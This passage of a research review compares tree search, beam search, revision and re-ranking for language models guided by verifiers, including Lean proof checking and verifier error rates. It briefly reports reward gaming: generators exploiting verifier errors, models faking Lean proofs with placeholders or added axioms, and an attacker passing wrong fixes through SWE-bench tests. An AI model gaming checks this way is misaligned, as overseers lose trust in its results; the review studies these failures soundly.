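| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The methods produced the same number of finished answers, but beam search used more computation. It sampled eight candidates at each step for every path it kept, so one finished answer took roughly as much generation as eight independent ones. Its lead at one answer therefore overstates the value of search. Its deficit at 32 answers is more striking because it also used about eight times as much computation there.

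Beam search fell behind because it discarded viable paths. Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that kept eight paths out of 64 candidates at each step. They called a partial answer viable if at least one of 4 completions on GSM8K, or 16 on MATH, reached the right final answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the generator had produced viable paths, but the value model had ranked all of them too low to keep. This happened most often when few candidates were viable, which is also when an overrated nonviable candidate is most likely to rank highest.

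One remedy is to choose paths partly at random. Yu and colleagues sampled which paths to keep, favoring those with higher scores, and used a temperature setting to control how much the scores mattered. At a temperature of 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0, so the choice is nearly random. Even so, at least one viable path survived more often than under strict ranking, by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 6.1 on MATH. The gain was 11.2 points on level 5 problems when the training data had contained only easier ones. Strict ranking presumably keeps many similar paths that share the same mistake. Yu and colleagues measured only whether viable paths survived, not whether the search then returned more right answers. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) describes a complete search based on the same principle, resampling partial answers at each step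 according to their scores from a process reward model.

### Small budgets and moderately hard problems

Coverage shows what a search loses, but a user receives only one answer. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the accuracy of that answer under beam search and re-ranking, with equal numbers of samples. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 to generate answers to 500 problems from MATH.

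The researchers first tried a process reward model trained on a public set of human labels for GPT-4's solutions. Even simple re-ranking selected wrong solutions that this model scored too highly, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differed from GPT-4's. They then trained a verifier on PaLM 2's own solutions, labeling each step by how often PaLM 2 reached the right answer from it.

Both methods chose the final answer by a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all solutions with the same result. Three solutions that reach 12 with scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 would beat a single solution that reaches 15 with a score of 0.9. The vote makes re-ranking a stronger baseline than taking the highest-scoring solution would, because several solutions with the same result can outweigh one overrated solution.

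With small budgets, beam search clearly beat re-ranking. The lead shrank as the budget grew towards its maximum of 256 samples, and beam search often fell behind. Results also depended on difficulty:

- On the two easiest of five levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew.
- On the next two levels, it consistently beat re-ranking.
- On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

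Snell and colleagues attribute the decline on easy problems to over-optimization, meaning the search found solutions that scored well for the wrong reasons. Some ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

They also tried to improve the scores by looking ahead. Before the verifier scored a step, the generator wrote up to three more, and the verifier scored the result. With equal compute, this generally did worse than the other methods, because looking three steps ahead quadrupled the compute needed for each sample. Chen and colleagues' search spent compute on an extreme form of lookahead, completing every partial query.

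The results on difficulty seem to conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, whose search fell furthest behind on hard problems. The different measures probably explain this. On a hard problem, independent sampling may produce one right answer among many wrong ones, which is enough for coverage but hard for a verifier to find. A search that concentrates on promising branches will miss the right answer on more problems. But when it finds the right answer, it may reach it several times, so a weighted vote can select it.

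Choosing the method by problem difficulty helped more than using either one throughout. With the best search setting for each difficulty level, Snell and colleagues roughly matched re-ranking with as few as a quarter of the samples, such as 16 instead of 64. A deployed system has to estimate the difficulty first. Doing this from the verifier's scores worked almost as well as using the correct answers, although some of the benefit disappeared at larger budgets. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also found that the best method depended heavily on the generator, the process reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

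### Fewer decisions in long reasoning

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, which make partial answers harder to judge. DeepSeek tried process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists both as unsuccessful attempts.

It gave three reasons for the trouble with process reward models. General reasoning has no obvious division into steps. Labeling steps as right or wrong is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. A generator trained to raise a verifier's scores learns to exploit the verifier's errors, so the developers have to keep retraining the verifier.

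DeepSeek's tree search was part of a training loop. A value model guided the search to answers, and those answers then served to train both the generator and the value model. Two things went wrong:

- Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position has moves. DeepSeek limited how often the search could extend each partial answer, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions.
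- The value model guided every step, and a precise one was hard to train, so the loop struggled to improve itself in the way that the Go program AlphaGo had.

These were failures of training. DeepSeek acknowledged that process reward models can re-rank answers or guide a search, and that Monte Carlo tree search can improve results with a value model trained beforehand. Elsewhere in the paper, DeepSeek gave another reason why value models struggle with long reasoning. A model may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so the final answer is harder to predict from a partial one.

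In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) avoided having to define steps by searching over blocks of 4,096 tokens. They trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million continuations of partial solutions. For each problem, they took 14 solutions, cut each at four random points, and had a small reasoning model write a continuation from every cut. The value model learned to predict whether a continuation would be right, wrong or unfinished at the length limit.

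The search sampled two continuations of each partial answer, kept the better half of all the candidates, and repeated this until the answers were complete. A weighted vote then chose the final answer. For larger budgets, the researchers ran several separate searches and pooled their answers. The generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and every method could generate the equivalent of 256 complete answers per problem. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four competition sets with 30 problems each.

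| Verifier | Weighted vote on 256 independent answers | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Value model, 1.5 billion parameters | 43.2 | 45.7 |
| Reward model trained on the same data, 1.5 billion | 40.6 | 42.3 |
| Math-Shepherd process reward model, 7 billion | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math process reward model, 7 billion | 39.8 | 40.2 |

This is some of the best evidence for search with a trained verifier, because both columns use the same scores and budget. With the new value model, search gained 2.5 points, or three problems out of 120, and was ahead on all four competitions. With the Qwen verifier, which Cinquin and colleagues also used, it gained only 0.4 points. An unweighted majority vote scored 39.7%, so the Qwen verifier added almost nothing in either role. Wang and colleagues suspect that the older verifiers weren't trained on such long reasoning.

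To check that the value model's guidance caused the gain, they ran the same search with randomly chosen blocks and kept the weighted vote at the end. Accuracy was lower at every budget. The vote also mattered, because search no longer had the same advantage over re-ranking when the system returned the highest-scoring answer instead.

The size of the blocks may explain why this search worked despite an imperfect verifier. Its answers averaged 11,219 tokens, or about three blocks, so errors had few chances to compound. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues tried blocks of 16 to 16,384 tokens. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best at all three budgets they tested, and smaller blocks lowered accuracy. The search may also have helped by avoiding answers that never finished. Up to half of the generator's ordinary answers hit the length limit, and the value model had learned to recognize that outcome.

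The value model also worked with larger generators, although its advantage over majority voting shrank. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, search scored 56.4% and majority voting scored 50.5%. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the scores were 61.0% and 59.6%. Majority voting used no verifier, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from search itself.

### Better search rules for the same verifier

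A search can also fail to make good use of a verifier's accurate scores. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov et al., 2026, ICAPS) tested a search modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. The generator was a fine-tuned Llama2-7B, and the verifier was a value network built on the same model. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and the Game of 24, with tokens per problem in brackets.

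| Method | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking, 32 answers | 53.4 (3,500) | 54.1 (2,500) |
| Standard search, small budget | 56.0 (500–2,000) | 74.4 (200–2,000) |
| Standard search, medium budget | 56.7 (6,000–8,000) | 84.3 (2,000–4,000) |
| Standard search, large budget | 53.6 (16,000–18,000) | 82.9 (4,000–6,000) |
| New search, small budget | 55.1 (500–2,000) | 71.6 (200–2,000) |
| New search, medium budget | 57.9 (6,000–8,000) | 83.4 (2,000–4,000) |
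| New search, large budget | 58.4 (16,000–18,000) | 85.3 (4,000–6,000) |

The accuracy of the standard search leveled off and then fell as the budget grew. Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the failed searches and found that most of the budget had gone to a few steps favored early on. Because the search then picked the step it had visited most, extra computation reinforced those early preferences.

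Their new search spends its budget in elimination rounds. With eight possible next steps and 24 simulations, it runs:

1. One simulation for each of the eight steps, after which it drops the four with the lowest scores.
2. Two simulations for each of the remaining four, after which it drops two.
3. Four simulations for each of the last two, after which it keeps the better one.

It also adds random noise to the initial ranking, so that it doesn't always start with the generator's most probable steps. With the same generator and value network, accuracy now kept rising with the budget, so the verifier was not the only cause of the standard search's decline. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing the elimination rounds lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

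Even the small-budget searches beat re-ranking with fewer tokens, by about 20 points on the Game of 24. In that game, a single early choice can make the target unreachable, so discarding bad openings helps. But the comparison may be unfair to re-ranking. Ugadiarov and colleagues say their search used the task's own reward for finished answers, while re-ranking used only the value network. If that reward came from checking the arithmetic, the search had better information.

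Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, changed the search rule according to how much of the budget is left. Monte Carlo tree search usually ranks a branch by its average score plus a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. Their version multiplies the bonus by ρ, the share of the token budget that remains:

rank = average score + ρ × exploration bonus

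At the start, ρ is 1 and the search tries many openings. When only a tenth of the budget is left, the bonus shrinks to a tenth of its starting size. Another term then favors branches closer to a finished answer, and the search becomes less likely to open new ones. This keeps it from using its last tokens on branches it can't finish.

The verifier was GenPRM-7B, a process reward model, and each method could generate 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 tokens per problem. The table gives percent accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B as the generator.

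| Problem set | Method | 10,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 5 | Re-ranking | 39.3 | 43.8 | 45.0 |
| | Standard tree search | 33.3 | 40.6 | 43.0 |
| | Budget-guided search | 39.3 | 46.5 | 44.3 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Re-ranking | 3.9 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| | Standard tree search | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| | Budget-guided search | 7.2 | 8.3 | 10.6 |

On MATH-500, standard tree search scored below re-ranking at every budget. Budget-guided search matched or beat re-ranking at the two smaller budgets but scored slightly lower at the largest, and its average lead was only 0.7 points. On AIME, it solved about five of the 60 problems on average, compared with three for re-ranking. As Snell and colleagues also found, search helped more on problems the generator rarely solved, though a difference of two problems is weak evidence.

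### Search with feedback from outside

Some successful searches branch over complete answers and combine fresh attempts with revisions. Snell and colleagues found that fresh attempts and revisions suit different problems. They fine-tuned PaLM 2 to revise its answers by showing it up to four wrong attempts followed by a right one. Because the model turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones, they used a verifier or a vote to pick the final answer from the whole chain of revisions. With this selection, a chain narrowly beat the same number of independent answers. Revisions alone worked best on easy questions, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on hard ones.

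In *Wider or Deeper?*, Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company Sakana AI describe a search method that, at each turn, either generates a new answer or revises an existing one. It uses the scores so far to estimate a range of likely scores for each option, draws a random value from each range, and follows the option with the highest draw. An option with few results has a wide range of plausible scores, so it still gets chosen sometimes.

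On programming and machine-learning engineering tasks, the method beat repeated sampling and standard Monte Carlo tree search with the same computational budget, using models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. But the search relied on outside feedback, such as whether a program passed public tests, rather than on a trained verifier. When Miyamoto and colleagues ran a version of the method on MATH-500 with GenPRM-7B as the verifier, it averaged 32.6%, ten points below re-ranking. The tasks and generators also differed, so the change of verifier may not fully explain the reversal.

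*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports another success with outside feedback. GPT-5 proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model, and the system ran the code to measure the results. It generated 80 ideas per round and used earlier results to guide later ideas. With the same number of ideas, the search matched best-of-n in the first round and beat it in the next two. Running experiments is slow, but their results are much harder to game than a learned score.

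### What equal budgets leave out

Most of these comparisons count only what the generator writes and leave out the verifier's computation, even though a search usually calls its verifier more often than re-ranking does. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) points out that a process reward model, often with 7 billion parameters or more, has to score every candidate step, which becomes a bottleneck in wide searches. It proposes checking steps first with a symbolic program that needs little compute. If the program rejects an average of 40% of candidates, the reward model scores only 4.8 of every eight.

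Scoring adds less than 1% to the computation in Wang and colleagues' value-guided search, because a small value model scores a block only once every 4,096 tokens. Miyamoto and colleagues limited the generator's tokens but not the verifier's computation. Their verifier was nearly as large as Llama-3.1-8B and scored every new step of the search, whereas re-ranking needed only one evaluation per complete answer. Including the verifier in the limit could erase their search's narrow lead on MATH-500.

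The choice of baseline can also make search look better than it is. Wei and colleagues cite typical gains of 10% to 40% for Monte Carlo tree search over greedy generation, but re-ranking also tends to beat greedy generation. They call for a standard way of reporting computation so that results from different studies can be compared.

Methods that use the same amount of computation can also take different amounts of time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared long single answers with a majority vote among shorter ones on MATH-500. The long answers needed fewer tokens for the same accuracy, but the vote could be 1.6 times as fast because the model wrote its answers in parallel. Re-ranking has the same advantage over tree search, which has to wait for the verifier's scores before writing the next step.

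## What happens when the verifier is nearly or exactly correct?

If verifier errors hold back tree search and iterative correction, both methods should do better without those errors. Both improved with Chen and colleagues' error-free oracle, but an oracle requires the answer in advance. An exact checker, such as the proof checker in the programming language Lean, can check answers to problems that nobody has solved. In studies that use Lean, revising rejected proofs often solves problems that a few samples missed. Branching over partial proofs adds little to the gains from revision, and it can do worse than one long, uninterrupted attempt.

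### What a proof checker guarantees

A theorem in Lean is a statement in a formal language, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks whether a proof establishes it. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) explains that a proof usually consists of tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. Lean either accepts a tactic or rejects it with an error message.

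An exact checker never accepts an incorrect proof. As with the oracle, tree search and iterative correction can therefore beat re-ranking only by producing correct proofs that independent sampling would miss.

The guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and the familiar identity (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* is false whenever *b* is larger than *a*. Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *VERITAS* that several statements in miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, are false or trivial as formalized.

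Researchers also have to close loopholes. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an unfinished proof compile, and a model could add an axiom that assumes the result. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT thesis on verified code, Yao (2026) rejected any answer containing such tricks. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) also required the original statement to appear word for word in the output, so that the model couldn't prove an easier one instead.

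The software around Lean can still cause false rejects. In miniF2F, 32 of the 244 test statements use notation that Lean has since retired, so no proof of those statements could pass until Acharya and colleagues updated the notation.

Lean does not evaluate whether an unfinished proof is likely to succeed. To prove that 4 is odd or even, a search might first choose to show that 4 is odd. Lean accepts this step, although the proof cannot be completed from there. The search therefore still has to estimate which partial proofs are viable, and those estimates can be wrong.

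Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, trained a value model to guide a search that can either revise a failed proof or start afresh. Each node in the search tree is a complete proof that Lean has rejected. The model learned from past searches to give high values to attempts that later revisions turned into proofs, and to rate a fresh start above attempts that never led to one. The search picks nodes at random, weighted by their values, so a node with a low value is less likely to be revised but can still be chosen.

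Exact checks can also be slow. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) studies systems that use a fast, noisy score to decide which answers to check exactly. Suppose writing and scoring an answer takes one unit of time, a check takes ten, one answer in five is right, and all the right ones are in the higher-scoring half. Checking every answer takes an average of 11/0.2 = 55 units per solved problem, while checking only the higher-scoring half takes (1 + 5)/0.2 = 30. Mistakes in the noisy score waste time, but they can't cause a wrong answer to be accepted.

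### Searching only where sampling fails

Acharya and colleagues' system, VERITAS, uses re-ranking first and searches only for the proofs that re-ranking didn't find:

1. A language model writes five complete proofs. If Lean accepts one, the system keeps it and moves to the next theorem.
2. Otherwise, the system keeps the accepted beginnings of the rejected proofs as the first branches of a tree. It then picks a partial proof, has the model write six ways to finish it, and adds any new accepted beginnings to the tree. It can repeat this up to ten times.

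In the second phase, the model sees the failed attempts from the chosen branch and Lean's error messages. A program also tries to repair individual failed steps with standard tactics, and a language model called the Critic rates the new branches.

One miniF2F theorem states that any number greater than 10 that is both a perfect square and a perfect cube is at least 64. All five of Claude Haiku 5.5's first proofs failed at the same step, showing that the cube root of a number below 64 is less than 4. Lean's message identified the failed step and what remained to be proved. The search kept the accepted steps before that one and instead proved the bound from the fact that a larger number has a larger cube.

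The search runs only on theorems that sampling failed to prove, so every additional proof comes from the search. It raised the solve rate on miniF2F from 71.7% to 86.9% with Claude Haiku 5.5, and from 61.1% to 82.8% with GPT-6 Luna. Luna, the weaker sampler, gained more points mainly because it had more theorems left to solve. The search proved 54% of the theorems left by Haiku and 56% of those left by Luna.

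These gains don't show that search beats re-ranking at equal cost. The second phase cost about four times as much per theorem as the first, so the same money could have paid for roughly 20 more samples for each unsolved theorem. The examples in the first-phase prompt were also mostly one-line proofs, which may have discouraged longer ones. The median accepted proof had two or three lines in the first phase and 13 or 17 in the second.

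Extra attempts alone might not have helped much, as one of the comparison methods suggests. In that method, the model wrote proof outlines for six more rounds without feedback from Lean, and automatic tactics filled the gaps. Haiku proved only two more theorems this way, and Luna four. But outlines differ from fresh complete proofs, so this isn't a direct test of longer sampling.

Acharya and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the number of theorems solved out of 244.

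| Version | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Five samples only | 175 | 149 |
| Full system | 212 | 202 |
| Only one round of search | 204 | 189 |
| Without Lean's error messages | 208 | 197 |
| Without the tree | 210 | 204 |
| Without automatic repair | 211 | 201 |
| Without the Critic | 213 | 207 |

Without the tree, one model proved two fewer theorems and the other proved two more. The search is then close to iterative correction, which evidently worked just as well. The tree lowered the cost of the search by about 10%. Extra rounds mattered more, adding 8 theorems with Haiku and 13 with Luna. Lean's messages added 4 or 5.

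The trees were also small. They averaged about three to five partial proofs and never had more than four levels. The system found about 70% of its additional proofs by the end of the first round. It found 10 of Haiku's 37 additional proofs and 17 of Luna's 53 by repairing or completing proofs that had almost worked, before asking the model for anything new.

The Critic made the search cheaper but slightly less successful. It estimated the chance of proving each remaining theorem, and theorems rated below 10% got two rounds instead of ten. Without the Critic, the search cost 41% more with Haiku and solved one more theorem, while with Luna it cost 26% more and solved five more. Even when the final check is exact, a wrong judgment about what is promising can make the search miss a proof.

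### Repairing failed steps or drawing more

Deng and colleagues compared repair with sampling inside a tree search that extends Lean proofs one tactic at a time. At each point, the generator proposed up to eight tactics. The search normally discarded failed tactics, but in the repair version a second model received each one with its error message and proposed a replacement.

On 1,990 theorems, one repair per failed tactic raised the solve rate from 34.8% to 38.7% with eight proposals at each point. It also raised the average time per theorem from 200 to 367 seconds. When both versions had the same time limit, the one with repair still solved more theorems at almost every limit. With eight proposals, its advantage grew from 0.6 percentage points at 100 seconds to 2.8 at 600 seconds.

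Those comparisons kept the number of proposals fixed, and repair looks less favorable when average time is considered. Five proposals with one repair solved 33.5% of the theorems in 192 seconds on average, while eight without repair solved 34.8% in 200 seconds. Deng and colleagues warn that these averages are distorted by theorems that reach the time limit. Still, drawing more proposals may be as good a use of time as repairing a few, at least until new proposals start to repeat old ones.

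The repair model turned only 6.2% of rejected tactics into valid steps. It fixed 14.6% of tactics that had made no progress, but only 1.8% of those with mismatched types. When the model was allowed up to three repair attempts, the first produced 84–96% of the total gain, so an exact error message was useful mainly for small, local mistakes.

In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026), a generalist model and a specialist model refined proofs using Lean's feedback and did better than repeated sampling with either model. Their solve rate was 12.8 percentage points higher than the average of the two models with 32 samples each, and they used 21.9% fewer model calls. Part of this gain may come from combining the models rather than from refinement.

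Sampling alone can also work very well with a generator trained to write proofs. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that its 32-billion-parameter model solved 93.03% of miniF2F with 2,048 independent attempts per theorem and no correction. The best earlier open model had solved 92.2% with 8,192 attempts. An exact checker makes such large samples useful because it never accepts a wrong proof in place of a right one.

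### Agent loops and tree search for verified code

Yao tested tree search on 423 programming tasks that each require a program and a Lean proof that the program meets its specification. The baseline was an agent loop, a form of iterative correction in which a model works within one conversation. The model can search Lean's mathematical library, submit an answer, read the errors and try again, with up to 50 model calls per task.

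In both tree searches, a parent agent chose which directions to pursue and assigned other agents to them. One search branched over partial proofs, and its agents started without the record of earlier library searches and failed attempts. The other branched over complete conversations, so its agents could keep this record. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the average number of tokens per task in brackets, counting repeated context once.

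| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | 95.0 (52,000) | 57.0 (105,000) |
| Tree search over conversations | 88.2 (55,000) | 54.8 (102,000) |
| Tree search over partial proofs | 67.8 (75,000) | 49.6 (85,000) |

Neither tree search beat the agent loop after 50 calls. All three methods had the same exact checker, so verifier errors can't explain the gap. The search over partial proofs lost useful information at each branch, and its new agents spent much of their time looking up results again. GPT-5.4 made 11.5 library searches per submission when it began a branch, compared with 5.3 in the first ten calls of the agent loop.

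Search hurt the stronger model more. With the better of the two search designs, GPT-5.4 scored 6.8 points lower than with its agent loop, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 2.2 points lower. The two models differed most in this respect on 62 hard tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, where GPT-5.4 solved 87.1% with the loop and 72.6% with search, while GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.7% with either. GPT-5.4 could make use of a long, unbroken attempt, which the parent's decisions interrupted.

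Search led early on these tasks. After 20 calls, GPT-5.4 had solved 22 tasks with search and 20 with the loop, and search had also used fewer tokens. Trying another approach may have helped when the first one was poor. The loop solved 22 more tasks between calls 20 and 30, which put it well ahead.

The thesis doesn't test re-ranking, so it can't show whether the loop would beat an equal number of independent attempts. It also covers only two models from one family, too few to establish how model strength affects the amount of computation search requires.

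### A panel that must agree unanimously

Proofs in ordinary language have no exact checker, but a system can require several fallible judges to agree. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, did this with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Their system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff, without a formal proof checker or other outside tools.

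Three versions of the model wrote 384 proofs per problem in total. Two specialist versions, one fine-tuned on examples and one trained with reinforcement learning, then each judged every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if it received the full score in all 16 judgments. If none passed, the generators used the judges' critiques to revise up to 16 of the best-scoring proofs, for up to eight rounds in total.

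Moshkov and colleagues measured the panel's errors on 300 proofs from a separate set of problems. A jury of three other models decided which proofs were correct. The last column of the table shows the average of the panel's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

| Judges and rule | False accepts | False rejects | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 73% |
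| Reinforcement-trained model, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 62% |
| Fine-tuned model, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 63% |
| Both specialists, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 59% |
| Both specialists, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 62% |
| Both specialists, 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 72% |

The submitted system used the rule with the lowest average accuracy. It rejected four out of five correct proofs, but false rejects do less harm in this search than false accepts. A false accept ends the search on a wrong proof, and no later stage writes another. After a false reject, the proof usually keeps a high average score, so the generators can revise it in the next round. If no proof passes in eight rounds, the system submits the highest-scoring one, which may be the correct proof it rejected. In the logic puzzles of Phua and colleagues, by contrast, a false reject could permanently remove a solution.

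Allowing two dissenting votes would have made early stopping much riskier. Based on the error rates, the unanimous panel accepted 23 correct and 2 incorrect proofs, while the 14-vote rule would have accepted about 50 correct and 30 incorrect ones, lowering precision from 92% to about 62%. If errors on different proofs were independent, a search that judged ten wrong proofs would accept at least one of them 11% of the time under the unanimous rule and 84% under the 14-vote rule. These rates overstate how often ordinary wrong answers would be accepted, because the audit contained unusually many high-scoring proofs. The 14-vote rule's estimated false-positive rate of 17% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.5% to 27.9%.

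Requiring unanimity works only if the judges make different mistakes. The fine-tuned model accepted eight incorrect proofs by itself, and the reinforcement-trained model rejected six of them. The other two passed every judgment by all three versions of the model. One had a minor gap. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument and received no points from the jury, and more votes from the same models would not have caught it.

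Revision seems to have produced accepted proofs for problems that more sampling did not reach. When the reinforcement-trained model worked alone, a second round of 128 revisions raised the number of problems with an accepted proof from 7 to 12 out of 30. In another experiment, adding about 128 fresh attempts by this model raised the number from 13 to 14. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments used different prompts and acceptance rules.

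### Teams of agents with a reliable score

Agents can also revise each other's work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 long tasks, such as speeding up code or formalizing a mathematical proof, where a program scores every submission. Each agent used Qwen3.8-27B and worked for 12 hours, and teammates shared their results on a forum.

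With 100 agents per task, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The average gain was 27%. On a project to formalize Carleson's theorem, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best independent agent scored 19.0. Wang and colleagues also ran a single team of 100 on four tasks, and the ten teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%.

This is re-ranking with teams in place of single answers. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *n* attempts is

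μ + σ × *a*ₙ

where *a*ₙ is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a machine-learning task, individual agents had a mean score of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the formula gives 81.7 for the best of 100. Teams had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives 92.1 for the best of ten. The predicted gain is 13%, and the measured gain was 17%. A single large team has no other attempts to choose from, so it gets only its mean score.

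The advantage of teams depends on a score they can trust. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. If the verifier had overrated that solution, resubmitting it would have spread the mistake through the team, although keeping teams independent would limit the damage to one of them.

Coordination also had drawbacks, as it did in Yao's experiments. Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected the reports. On the three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than both ordinary teams and independent agents at every budget. The workers had to wait for the manager and couldn't learn directly from each other.

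The comparison has only 10 or 11 team runs per task, so the result for ten teams usually comes from a single group of ten. Teams also helped less on tasks that a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could already do well alone.

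## How accurate are current verifiers, and is 90% a general threshold?

Most tasks have no exact checker, so a language model or a set of tests has to judge the answers. In studies from 2025 and 2026, such verifiers mostly fell well short of 90% accuracy. The 90% figure comes from one generator and one search procedure, with purely random errors, so it isn't a general threshold.

### Putting the figures on one scale

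Most studies report false accepts and false rejects, while the 90% figure refers to τ, the accuracy setting in the simulation by Chen and colleagues. Pairwise accuracy connects the two. Suppose a verifier passes right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, its verdicts are independent, and a coin toss settles ties. Then

pairwise accuracy = *t*(1 − *f*) + ½[*tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*)] = (1 + *t* − *f*) / 2

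This is also the average of the verifier's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. In the simulation, *t* = τ and *f* = 1 − τ, so the formula gives τ when answers are simply right or wrong.

Chen and colleagues' measure gives no credit for ties, so the simulated verifier scores only 81% at τ = 0.9 and needs a τ of about 0.95 to reach 90%. Verifiers that return a probability seldom produce ties, so the two ways of counting nearly agree for them. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 90.0% on Spider was therefore at least as good as τ = 0.9 in the simulation. Even so, tree search solved slightly fewer questions than re-ranking when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the verifier.

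### Mathematics

Rule-based checkers compare a final answer with a known one, so they can grade a benchmark but can't guide a search on a new problem. They rarely accept a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 synthesis of 58 studies found that these checkers accept an average of 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science, where answers take more varied forms.

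Language models err in both directions. The first two rows of this table come from Gupta and Joshi. They take the first from a 2025 paper by Cai and colleagues and don't name the model. The other two come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 14 open models and GPT-4o judged one another's answers without a reference answer. The last column applies the formula above.

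| Verifier | Answers judged | False accepts | False rejects | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 75% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | Test sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | – | at most 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths answers by Qwen3-32B | 83% | – | at most 58.5% |

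The two upper limits assume that Qwen2.5-72B accepted every right answer. Even then, it would have been barely better than chance on Qwen3-32B's answers. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators tend to contradict themselves, which a verifier can spot. A strong generator is more likely to make one early mistake, such as a missed case, and then reason consistently from it.

Verifiers have more trouble recognizing right answers on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi report that the same verifier rejected 49.0% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, and on hard problems 39.1% of false rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A more capable verifier didn't help much on hard maths problems, where average accuracy leveled off at around 65%.

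Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably judge the same answers more accurately. But generators have improved too, and their remaining mistakes are harder to find.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared 37 open models and found that verifiers accept more wrong answers when the solutions resemble their own. Models that solved more problems were more accurate verifiers overall, but accepted more of their own wrong answers. Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family than the model that wrote the solution. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic puzzles, and smaller on questions where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

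### Proofs, code and agent tasks

The best-balanced of the Nemotron juries described above averaged 73% on written olympiad proofs. Formal proofs avoid such judging errors only if the formal statement is right. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 system that translated answers into Lean before trying to prove them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. An audit of five Lean benchmarks the same year reported 4,833 defects, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

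Code tests can also be fooled. In another 2026 audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker searched for incorrect fixes that would pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and 28.5% with several. Tests written by language models had the opposite fault, rejecting the reference fix 61.9% of the time.

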